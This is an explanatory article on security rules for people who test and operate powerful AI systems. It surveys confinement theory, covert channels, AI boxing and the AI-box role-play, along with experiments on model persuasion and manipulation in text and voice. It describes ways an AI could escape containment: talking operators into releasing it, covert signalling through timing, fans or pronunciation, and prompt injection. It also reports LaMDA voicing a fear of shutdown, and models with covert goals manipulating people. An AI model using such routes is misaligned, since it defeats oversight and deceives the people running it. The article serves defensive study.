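# Information-security rules for people who test and operate powerful AI systems

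## Why operators of powerful AI systems need security rules

Information-security rules for operators of powerful AI systems govern which channels can carry information between a system and the people who work with it, what information may pass through them, who may use them and who must give approval first. In the literature, "powerful" can refer to the most capable models that companies build today or to hypothetical machines more intelligent than any human, which are the subject of most of the older theory. An *operator* is a person who gives such a system tasks, reads its answers or runs its equipment. A *tester* is an operator, either on the developer's staff or from outside, whose job is to find out what the system can and will do.

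### One session with an unreleased model

Suppose a tester has access to an unreleased model. She wants to know how well it finds security flaws, so she types a question and pastes in a short program from a colleague. The model describes a flaw and provides a corrected program, along with a command that installs a missing component. She finds the answer convincing and runs the command on her laptop.

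Information passed at more points than the question and the answer. Her question showed what she was looking for. The pasted program contained whatever the colleague had left in it, perhaps a password or a server name, and any text that a stranger had inserted before the colleague copied it. The answer appeared on her screen and, as she read it, influenced what she believed. When she ran the command, the model's output affected a computer that the model was not connected to. If she asks a follow-up question, its wording will show which parts of the answer she accepted. An observer could also learn something from how long the model took to reply.

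Each of these paths is a *channel*, meaning any route by which information passes between a person and the system. An *input channel*, such as a keyboard, microphone or file upload, carries information to the system, and an *output channel* carries it from the system to people or other machines. The delay before the reply could serve as a *covert channel*, which carries information although nobody designed it to. The tester was using a *verbal interface*, which works in ordinary language, typed or spoken. A *brain-computer interface* (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the nervous system, stimulates it, or does both.

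Harm can take three directions through a session like this.

A powerful AI system can influence its operator. If she installs a component the system recommended and it is the wrong one, the system may have made a mistake or may have manipulated her. *Social engineering* means getting a person to break a security rule by deceiving, pressuring or persuading them. Human fraudsters do it routinely. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explored whether an AI could do it too in his AI-box experiment, a role-play in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. Victims can break a rule without knowing it. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) observes that the action that releases a system can look harmless, especially to someone who does not understand what plugging in a particular cable does.

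An operator can also do harm by disclosing or entering confidential data or details of the system's safeguards, or by giving the system an instruction that nobody should give. Most such cases will be accidental, and Babcock and colleagues expect the stress of high-stakes work to cause more mistakes. They also consider the possibility that an employee deliberately releases a system for ideological reasons. Security staff use the term *insider risk* for the risk that someone with authorised access does harm, deliberately or not.

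Finally, an outsider can use the model to reach the tester. If the model treats the stranger's text in the pasted program as an instruction instead of data, this is *prompt injection*, and the stranger can shape what the tester reads without ever meeting her. An outsider can also try to reach the model through the tester, by bribing her or using a false identity. Babcock and colleagues thought a laboratory with a working prototype of a human-level system would probably attract espionage.

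### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists faced a version of this problem long before they had capable AI. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a service, which is a program that belongs to someone else. The service may do its job badly, in which case the customer has the wrong output as evidence. It may also pass the data to its owner, which generally leaves no sign. The confinement problem is how to prevent such leaks by any program, including one written to leak data.

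Lampson described three kinds of channels through which a service can leak information to its owner. Storage channels include files that the service writes and the owner later reads. Legitimate channels have a proper purpose but can carry extra information, such as the bill, since the owner must get a copy. Covert channels are "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the service's effect on the load of a shared computer.

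A service can leak information through very slight effects on the machine it runs on. For example, many systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. The service can therefore signal by opening a file for reading or leaving it alone. The owner's program then tries to open the same file for writing, and whether it succeeds conveys one *bit*, the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. With two more files to keep sender and receiver in step, the service can send a stream of bits without writing anything. Background noise slows such a channel but does not close it, because a suitable code will get the message through as long as the service has any effect on the machine's load.

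Lampson first required that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next. Forbidding it to call any other program would then be enough, but he thought that rule "quite impractical". He therefore let it call programs that the customer trusts, and required that any untrusted program in the chain of calls be confined too. For the legitimate and covert channels he proposed masking, which means that the customer determines what goes into them. For example, the customer works out the bill, and the owner accepts or rejects it. A supervising program enforces the customer's specification, slowing the service down if necessary.

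Where enforcement costs too much, the customer can accept some leakage but cap the amount. If every bill must be a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024, one bill can carry at most 10 bits of information, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and twenty bills can carry at most 200 bits.

A ceiling on information is not always a ceiling on harm. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, points out that an ordinary program has no reason to prefer the most damaging fact in a record to any other fragment, whereas a program that reasons about its reader can spend its whole allowance on that fact. Whether a person has a particular diagnosis takes one bit. On this analysis a ceiling limits harm only if at least one of three conditions holds:

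- the sender does not act strategically;
- sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge to settle, without discussion, which fact the signal stands for;
- the remaining capacity is smaller than the information content of the most harmful fact.

The last condition is easy to meet when the harm is spread over thousands of bits, but meeting it for the diagnosis means closing the channel. Schroeder de Witt's case is theoretical and includes no experiment. It shows that a small leak can be disastrous, but not how often a real system would exploit one.

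### Sealing off an intelligent system

Lampson's rules let a confined program send anything to its caller, because the caller is the party whose data need protection. This is a problem in a test of a powerful AI system, where the caller is the operator and one way the system could escape is through the operator. Masking is little help, since an answer that the operator fixed in advance would tell her nothing.

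In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered whether people could safely study machines more intelligent than themselves by building them inside a simulated world from which nothing can leak. He concluded that a truly leakproof arrangement is "impossible, or at least pointless", because a system must have some effect on us to be of any use or interest. At the least we have to observe it, and observing it lets information out.

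Chalmers notes that the builders of the simulated world will presumably have some way to give the system more access, such as an internet connection, so whether it gets out depends on their decision. A system that can talk to them can offer them reasons to release it, such as diseases it could cure or lives it could save in the coming days. Even without conversation, a system with access to human texts could model its observers' psychology and act in ways that lead them to release it. Chalmers concludes that information must not leak in either, so designers would have to withhold facts about people and remove any quirk of the simulated world that hints at a designer. He expects that a machine far more intelligent than humans would still find a way out.

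The two parts of Chalmers's argument deserve different degrees of confidence. The first, that observing a system lets information out of it, is true by definition. The second, that a superintelligent system that tried to leave would almost certainly succeed, is a forecast about how much power intelligence gives over people, and his only experimental support for it is a footnote citing Yudkowsky's role-plays. Chalmers still thinks that keeping early systems in a simulated world with no built-in exits and no communication would probably give people a period in which to observe them safely, and would almost certainly be safer than giving them bodies.

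*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) defines a machine as contained if neither its computation nor any of its outputs encodes or entails a leak of classified information. Sealing the machine off completely makes every fact about the real world classified, so the machine cannot help with any real problem. Whether a contained machine is useful therefore depends on which information is classified, and someone has to decide that.

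In *Leakproofing the singularity*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2011) formalised the problem Chalmers had raised. He defined AI confinement as the challenge of restricting an artificially intelligent entity to an environment where it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless the authority in charge of the confinement has approved the exchange. This definition covers information going in as well as the outward leaks that concerned Lampson, and it makes authorisation the test. *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy's essay for general readers, gives examples of both kinds of channel. A text terminal is a legitimate channel, and a processor's cooling fan becomes a covert one if the system can vary it to signal in Morse code.

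*Containment*, the usual term today, means keeping an AI system from affecting or informing the outside world except through permitted channels. Older texts also say "boxing". Its proponents claim little long-term value for it. Yampolskiy hopes it will give researchers some time, and Babcock and colleagues call it a tool for testing systems until they have properties, such as a disposition to accept correction, that make a container unnecessary.

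### Who the operators are, and what agents change

In late 2026 the operators of the most capable systems include the laboratories' own staff and a growing number of outsiders. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that until recently outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Some now work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six of its people to spend four months at OpenAI. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that six companies have made a non-binding promise to hire an external auditor by 31 December.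 If they keep it, more outsiders will follow.

Governments test too, though their access is less certain. Under an order described in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the US government asks companies to show it powerful new models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar testing, but *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September that the institute would not get the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

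The early literature described one person sitting at a terminal and a machine answering. Babcock and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring, since a developer can carefully screen and train a handful of people. But much of the work now goes to *agents*, models that carry out a task in many steps with the help of other software. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI independently complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide to agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions.

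Such agents depart from nearly every condition that the theorists set. An agent that works across sessions needs memory, which Lampson wanted programs to do without. It is also useful because it calls other programs, something he wanted to limit. Each call can return text that no operator wrote, so outsiders have many more places to plant their own. Language models learn from human writing, so Chalmers's advice to withhold facts about human beings can't be applied to them. The operator also no longer reads every line before the agent acts. She may see a summary that the agent wrote after hours of work, or a request to approve one step whose background she hasn't followed. Rules about the conversation still matter then, but she also needs rules about what the agent may read, what it may do unasked and which people can direct it.

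### Rules for a hostile system and rules for any system

Some security rules make sense only if the system may work against its operators, such as restricting it to a few yes-or-no answers or preventing it from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. These rules can burden research. Babcock and colleagues classify containment as light, medium or heavy by how much it does so, and they expect developers in a competitive race to refuse the heavy kind because whoever adopted it would fall behind.

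Other rules are useful even if the system never deceives anyone, so people who doubt that AI will scheme have as much reason as anyone else to adopt them. Keeping passwords out of prompts, recording sessions, and requiring a second person's agreement before an irreversible step all guard against ordinary error and against outsiders. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), an earlier paper by Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, identifies accidents and defects as sources of the risk, neither of which requires a hostile machine.

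Testers cannot reserve the stricter, more expensive rules for systems known to be dangerous, because they are hired to find out whether a system is dangerous. Chalmers notes that even when designers mean a system to be benign, people will want to verify that it is before giving it free access to the world. Until then, the stricter rules are a precaution because no one knows whether the system is safe, and relaxing them requires evidence about that particular system. How much evidence is enough depends partly on what the system could do to a person through words alone.

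## What a text conversation can do to an operator

A system that can only produce text needs a person to carry out any action, and that person can refuse. The danger of a text interface therefore depends on how reliably operators would refuse when a rule forbids an action and a capable system gives them reasons to take it. Since 2002, volunteers have role-played this situation with a human playing the AI, but under poor controls. More recently, researchers have run well-controlled experiments with real models, but these have mostly studied the opinions of members of the public, not whether operators follow a rule.

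### The AI-box experiment

Yudkowsky thought that an AI far beyond the human level could persuade its makers to release it from sealed hardware, even if it could communicate with them only by text. His opponents thought this setup would be safe because the makers could always refuse. He devised the AI-box experiment to settle the argument. Since no AI that capable existed, he offered to play one himself, against people who advocated this kind of confinement and said they could not imagine being persuaded.

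After two games, Yudkowsky wrote down the rules. The two players talk in a private text channel for at least two hours. The "gatekeeper" alone decides whether to release the AI, and wins by not releasing it. He may resist by any means, including ignoring the arguments or dropping out of character, but he has to keep talking. The AI player may lie, threaten and promise anything within the fiction, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The AI player also decides the result of any test the gatekeeper claims to run, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer and tests it, the AI player can say that it works. Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree.

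Yudkowsky, playing the AI, agreed to pay the gatekeeper $10 if the AI stayed in during the first game, in March 2002, and $20 in the second, in July. Both gatekeepers let him out. Three later games had stakes of up to $5,000. The wiki article *AI-box experiment* quotes him as saying that he won one of them and lost two, which makes his record three wins in five games.

Yudkowsky's three wins in five games are enough to refute the claim that nobody who has firmly made up his mind can be persuaded by text. If a human can do this, a more persuasive machine presumably can too. But the games provide almost no evidence of how often it would happen. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, three successes in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. In fact, Yudkowsky played only with people who already had a position on AI boxing and wanted to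 test it. Such a person may be curious about what happens if he gives in, and releasing a pretend AI harms no one. The two losses came in games with higher stakes, which fits the idea that people resist better when they have something to lose, but five games are too few to rule out chance.

The secrecy rule is meant to stop outsiders from learning which argument worked and telling themselves that it would not have worked on them. But it also prevents anyone from checking whether the gatekeepers yielded to something a real AI could use. For example, a player might have argued that a reported release would make the public take the danger more seriously, which would be a reason to lose the game but not to release a real AI. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

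Others have repeated the game with mixed results. Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, report that Justin Corwin played 26 games with no time limit against people he had approached himself, and that he and Yudkowsky both got out in many of their games but not all. A player called Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, described one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI, and then rewrote the rules because he found Yudkowsky's lacking. A gatekeeper who lost and an AI player who found the game "generally frustrating" have also written first-hand accounts. These results can't be added up to give a success rate, because the players chose to take part and chose whether to write about it.

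The frustrated player had designed nanobots, which the gatekeeper's imaginary engineers checked, and complained that having them released into the atmosphere did not count as a win. Yudkowsky's rules require the gatekeeper to let the AI out knowingly and voluntarily, so the AI cannot win through a trick or a dangerous gift. Under these rules, a tester who ran a harmful command because a model recommended it would still have won as the gatekeeper. In this respect, the game is harder for the AI than a real laboratory would be. But it is also easier in one way, because the gatekeeper decides alone and may not consult anyone. Yudkowsky suggested a version with a committee of gatekeepers but left it to others to try.

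### Persuasion against a paid human rival

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion with a quiz of ten two-choice questions. The 888 quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and the rest had a chat partner, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the partner was secretly told to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, and human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew that the partner might be an AI and that its input might not be helpful.

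People taking the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Accuracy fell to 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and to 62.4% when a human did. Claude therefore lowered accuracy about twice as much as a paid human did, even though the quiz takers had been warned and lost money by believing it. Claude was also slightly better at helping, raising accuracy to 82.4% when it argued for the right answer, compared with 78.0% for a human. Most attempts to mislead still failed. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer in 46% of the cases where Claude argued for it, and people working alone were wrong about 30% of the time.

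Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank as the quiz went on. It started at about 13 points and fell by roughly one point with each question, while the humans' success held steady. The decline came from the questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Once a quiz taker had resisted such an attempt and remained at least 80% confident of the right answer, compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Resisting a human persuader had no such effect. People apparently learn to discount a machine's arguments after catching it arguing for a wrong answer. An operator who works with one system for months has many more chances to catch it, but Claude argued for the wrong answer half the time by design, and a system that is nearly always right would give its operator little practice in doubting it.

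Liu and colleagues ran a follow-up with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3. It was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders in the first experiment, but it was better than those persuaders at misleading people.

### What makes a model persuasive

The largest study of the causes is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A model's effect is the difference in points between the final ratings of the people it tried to persuade and those of a control group.

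Model size mattered less than many had feared. A tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. *Post-training*, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size, but that OpenAI had post-trained differently, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also tried post-training aimed directly at persuasion. They trained a second model to predict which reply would change a reader's mind most, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at every turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that two open models achieved without it.

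Prompting had a similar effect. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Prompts based on moral appeals or sympathetic listening did worse than that basic instruction. Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average, even though some versions gave the model a person's initial opinion, the reasons for it, and details such as age and party. The estimated effect of combining the most effective settings was 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start.

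Ordinary post-training changed GPT-4o's persuasiveness so much that a tester can't assume a new version of a familiar model will influence her only as much as the last one did. A system also doesn't need to know much about a reader to persuade her, at least on political questions, but the experiment didn't cover the kind of knowledge a colleague has, such as which deadline she is worried about.

The common factor behind the gains was the number of checkable claims a model made. Accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. When the newer GPT-4o was prompted to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, since a model told to fabricate was no more persuasive. This makes a model's answers harder to check, because the most persuasive answers contain the most claims and a larger share of those claims are wrong.

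### Are models more persuasive than people?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people. The pooled difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, measured with Hedges' *g*, which corrects for small samples.

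The studies' results varied far more than chance would explain, so that average hides real differences. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message rather than a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, now very old models. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found a conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The meta-analysis's search for studies ended in May 2025. Its result fairly summarizes what earlier models could do, much of it in one-off messages, but is a poor guide to how a current model could affect an operator in conversation.

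A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with much stronger human opponents. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The models were more persuasive than every group of human persuaders, including the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), and 19 professional canvassers. They beat the debaters even though the debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

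| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they achieved (points) | Models' lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that showed them how their earlier conversations had gone and what the AI would have written in their place. No individual debater or lay persuader reached the models' average.

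The lead disappeared when the researchers limited the models to human length and speed. A debater sent about 54 words after a minute and a half, while an unrestricted model sent almost 300 words at once. Under the limits, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and were exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters. Even a slowed model is therefore about as persuasive as a champion debater who has trained against it. Readers were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with readers' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

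Most of the change had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters for elections, but it matters less for an operator who has to decide during the conversation whether to run a command, because losing the belief later doesn't undo the action.

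### From opinions to actions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to act, because changing a political opinion requires nothing of a participant. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition on a separate website, giving their name and email address. Compared with a chat on a neutral subject, a conversation with a persuading model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

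Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between how much a conversation changed opinions and how many signatures it produced. The prompt to supply facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the techniques. Models can therefore influence both opinions and actions, but an opinion study that ranks models by how far they shift opinions does not show which of them would get a person to act.

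Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. If that pattern holds in a laboratory, the operators most likely to break a rule after talking to a system are those who already thought the rule pointless or already felt some sympathy for the system.

In the last experiment with canvassers, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

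In 2024, Google DeepMind ran tests closer to an operator's work on its Gemini 1.0 models, which are now several generations old. The model acted as a helpful assistant with a hidden goal, such as getting a paid participant to click on a suspicious link or run a piece of code. Across the whole evaluation, which also covered abilities such as hacking, DeepMind found no strong dangerous capabilities but some early warning signs.

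A newer and broader study from the company, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. It defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One group talked to a model that had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. A second talked to a model with the same goal but instructions not to deceive. A third read cards that favoured one side.

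Afterwards participants could act on their view, and the results depended heavily on the subject:

- In the investment task, 62% of those who had talked to the manipulative model staked bonus money on their chosen strategy, as did 60% of those who had talked to the other model and 52% of the card readers.
- On public policy, the shares willing to sign a petition were 40%, 39% and 34%. Donations did not differ significantly.
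- On supplements, neither model had a significant effect on what people did.

Because the cards were one-sided as well, these figures show what conversation added to slanted reading, which is probably less than its whole effect.

Telling the model to manipulate people changed its language much more than its success. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the replies from the model told to manipulate contained at least one manipulative technique. The model given only a goal and told not to deceive anyone still used such techniques in 8.8% of its replies, and it was about equally successful. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, so an operator who watches for emotional pressure may miss the conversations that influence her.

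### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

No participant in these experiments broke an employer's rule, but a Google engineer did in 2022, after long text conversations with a model he was testing.

Blake Lemoine was testing whether LaMDA, Google's conversational model, produced discriminatory or hateful language. *The Washington Post* reported in June 2022 that he had come to believe the model was sentient. In their conversations, LaMDA produced statements about its rights and a fear of being switched off. Lemoine took his case to managers, who rejected it, and tried to get the model a lawyer. Google put him on paid leave in early June for breaching its confidentiality policy. Days later he published a transcript of the conversations, and in July the company dismissed him.

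A system can influence an operator without planning to, and nobody has shown that LaMDA was trying to bring any of this about. Google had trained it for open-ended conversation, and a model that has learned from human writing readily produces text about feelings when someone asks about its feelings. The security problem does not depend on whether LaMDA was sentient, because a tester who sincerely believes that a system is a person with interests has a moral reason to break rules on its behalf, even if the belief is false.

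One case can't show how common this is. Lemoine said his religious beliefs had shaped his view, so another tester might have read the same words differently. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. But Lemoine was a technically trained employee, not a stranger recruited online for a few pounds, and he knew he was talking to a machine and knew his employer's rules.

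### Would a trained employee break a rule?

A system could get an operator to break a rule in two ways, and the evidence is stronger for one than for the other. It could mislead her about the facts so that she breaks the rule without realising it, for example by installing a component that the system has convinced her is harmless. Or it could persuade her that breaking the rule is justified, so that she does it knowingly.

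The experiments are fairly good evidence that a model can lead an operator to believe something false. The quiz takers had a financial incentive to answer correctly and had been warned that their partner might mislead them, but Claude still lowered their accuracy by 15 points. Readers in the canvasser study could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. An expert would do better in her own field, but testers often ask a model about things they can't easily check, which is one reason for using it.

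There is much weaker evidence that a text conversation can get an operator to break rules knowingly. It comes from the AI-box games, whose gatekeepers risked little, and from cases like Lemoine's. The petitions and donations show that a few minutes of text can get people to act, but these were small, lawful acts that the experimenters had invited. No participant faced dismissal for signing, had been trained to refuse, or could ask a colleague first. Ethics boards also rule out the most informative experiment, in which a model would try to get people to do something really harmful. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues that a hostile system's attempts to sway an AI company's employees would probably succeed within the next few years, but this is a forecast based on growing capabilities and weak present defences.

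Other differences between operators and study participants could make operators either less or more open to persuasion. An operator knows she is dealing with a machine, but that may protect her less than one would expect because, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. Unlike the models in the experiments, a model at work normally has no instructions to persuade. But researchers in this field regard attention as the main obstacle to persuasion outside a paid study, since most people won't spend ten minutes reading a chatbot's case for something, and an operator is paid to read what the system writes every working day.

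The averages in these studies are also the wrong measure for security, because a breach needs only one person to give way once, whereas a campaign needs to move many people a little. If each conversation has a probability *p* of ending in a breach, and conversations are independent, the probability of at least one breach in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, the probability of at least one breach in a thousand conversations is about 63%. Real conversations are not independent, because an argument that works on one operator may work on her colleagues, and some people are easier to persuade than others.

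Experiments of the usual size can't detect rates this low. Suppose researchers ran 1,000 realistic conversations with trained staff and saw no breaches. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as three in a thousand, and at that rate the next 1,000 conversations would have a 95% chance of producing at least one breach.

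## What speech adds to the risk

Speaking to a model is riskier than typing the same words because of what accompanies them: the operator's voice, noise in the room, the tone of the reply and the pressure to respond quickly. Researchers have not established that models persuade people better by voice than by text. There is firmer evidence about how much a recording discloses and how easily someone can fake a voice.

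### From microphone to listener

If the tester who was looking for security flaws asks her question aloud, the microphone picks up her voice and anything else audible in the room, perhaps a colleague discussing a different project. If she typed it instead, the system would receive only the text she entered.

In the older design, which Quartz (2026) likens to a relay, a speech recogniser turns the recording into text, a language model answers in text, and a third program reads the answer aloud. The language model never receives the sound, so it gets no information from the speaker's tone. It may still receive a misheard word, which can reverse the meaning of a sentence if the word is "not".

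Other models take in audio directly. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model's safety document, describes a single neural network that handles text, sound and images. Such a model receives pitch, hesitation and background noise along with the words. GPT-4o, which has since been retired, replied to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person.

A model that generates its own speech controls how the answer sounds, which a transcript does not record. If a synthetic voice could pronounce each word in two slightly different ways that a recording preserved, a 100-word answer could carry 100 hidden bits, ten times the capacity of Lampson's bill. This is a possible capacity, not an observed leak. But OpenAI graded most of GPT-4o's spoken answers from their text alone, and acknowledged that the audio could have properties the text did not capture, such as sound effects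 or a change of voice.

At the last step, the operator listens to the answer. She can reread a typed answer and compare its claims, but she has to remember a spoken one or ask for it again, and the conversation moves on quickly. Uberti and Malkani, two OpenAI engineers, explain that older voice systems used a small model to guess when the user had finished talking. GPT-Live, the company's current voice system, has no such step because it is *full-duplex*, meaning that it takes in sound while it speaks. According to OpenAI, it can say "mhmm" while the user is talking, and it keeps the conversation going while a stronger model works on a hard question in the background. This makes talking to it more natural, but it also makes a long silence feel awkward. With a typed message, the operator can consult a colleague before replying.

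### Persuasion by voice

In 2024 OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o's voice could shift Americans' party preferences. More than 3,800 participants, all in states without a close Senate race, listened to a recorded clip or held a conversation, with either the model or a human speaking to them. The model's clips were 78% as effective as the human clips, and its conversations were 65% as effective as the human ones. A week later, the model's effect had almost disappeared. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk as low for voice and marginally medium for text, but it used different methods to study each, so the ratings do not show that the model was less persuasive in speech than in text.

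Those results are now old. Newer models have overtaken expert human persuaders in text, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech, and they caution that speech differs from text in many ways besides speed.

A newer experiment shows that a spoken conversation can change opinions even when nobody tells the model to persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. A control group recorded their own views without talking to a model. When the researchers told the model to hold the view that feminism had not gone far enough, it moved people 0.96 points in that direction on a 0-to-10 scale, relative to the control group. When they told it to hold the opposite view, it moved people 0.38 points the other way, and with no assigned view it moved them 0.37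 points towards "not far enough".

Participants rated the conversations as about equally persuasive whichever view the model expressed, although the actual shifts in their opinions differed. When the model was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users or avoided challenging them, the conversations felt more persuasive but did not change opinions more. An operator may therefore misjudge whether a voice is persuading her. The study covered one model and one topic, and it did not compare spoken conversations with typed ones.

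*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion in both text and audio. GPT-5 argued against each participant's initial view over four turns and changed more minds than a control conversation did, both in text (32 people) and in audio (24 people). The groups were small enough that the study could easily have missed a real difference between text and audio, and the audio group could read a transcript during the conversation.

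Earlier comparisons of voice and text do not settle the matter either. In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*, Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues describe the results as mixed. *Is voice really persuasive?* (2022) suggests that the two might differ because a voice may make an assistant seem more human and may change how much mental effort the conversation takes. If listening is harder work than reading, people have less attention left to notice an attempt to persuade.

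Speech could also make a model less persuasive by limiting how much it can say. In the text experiments, models lost their lead over coached debaters when researchers restricted them to human length and speed, and a model that speaks at a normal pace always has a similar limit. The conversations that Frantzi and colleagues recorded averaged 1,310 words in 10.4 minutes, or about 126 words a minute for both speakers together, which is less than half of what an unrestricted model typed in one message. If models persuade mainly by supplying many claims, speech should make them less persuasive, but tone and time pressure may make them more persuasive. Only a large experiment that randomly assigned people to speech or text could show which effect is bigger.

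### Attachment over weeks of use

An operator who becomes attached to a system has a motive to bend rules for it, as Lemoine did after long typed conversations. OpenAI saw early signs of attachment in tests of GPT-4o, when users said things like "This is our last day together."

The company and MIT then ran a four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day through text, a neutral professional voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They planned the comparison between voice and text in advance, according to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

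People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.16 minutes a day on average, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. After adjustment for time spent, voice users were less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users, but the differences were tiny, with coefficients of −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one on a scale from 1 to 5. The differences also faded as daily use rose. Among heavy users, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more compulsive use than text was.

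Among heavy users, people assigned non-personal topics became more dependent than people who could talk about anything. This is directly relevant to operators because their conversations are mostly about work. But the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so the heavy users may have differed from the start. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, while a tester may spend hours with a system.

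Newer voice models have not clearly improved on this point. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that, on deliberately difficult prompts, the new model scored 0.82 for safe handling of emotional reliance, compared with 0.88 for the previous model. The difference was not statistically significant.

### What a recording discloses

A person's voice can reveal who they are. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify people by their voices, and the rate of correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%. This training affects only the model's answers. The system still receives the speaker's voice, and anyone who stores the recording also has a copy of it.

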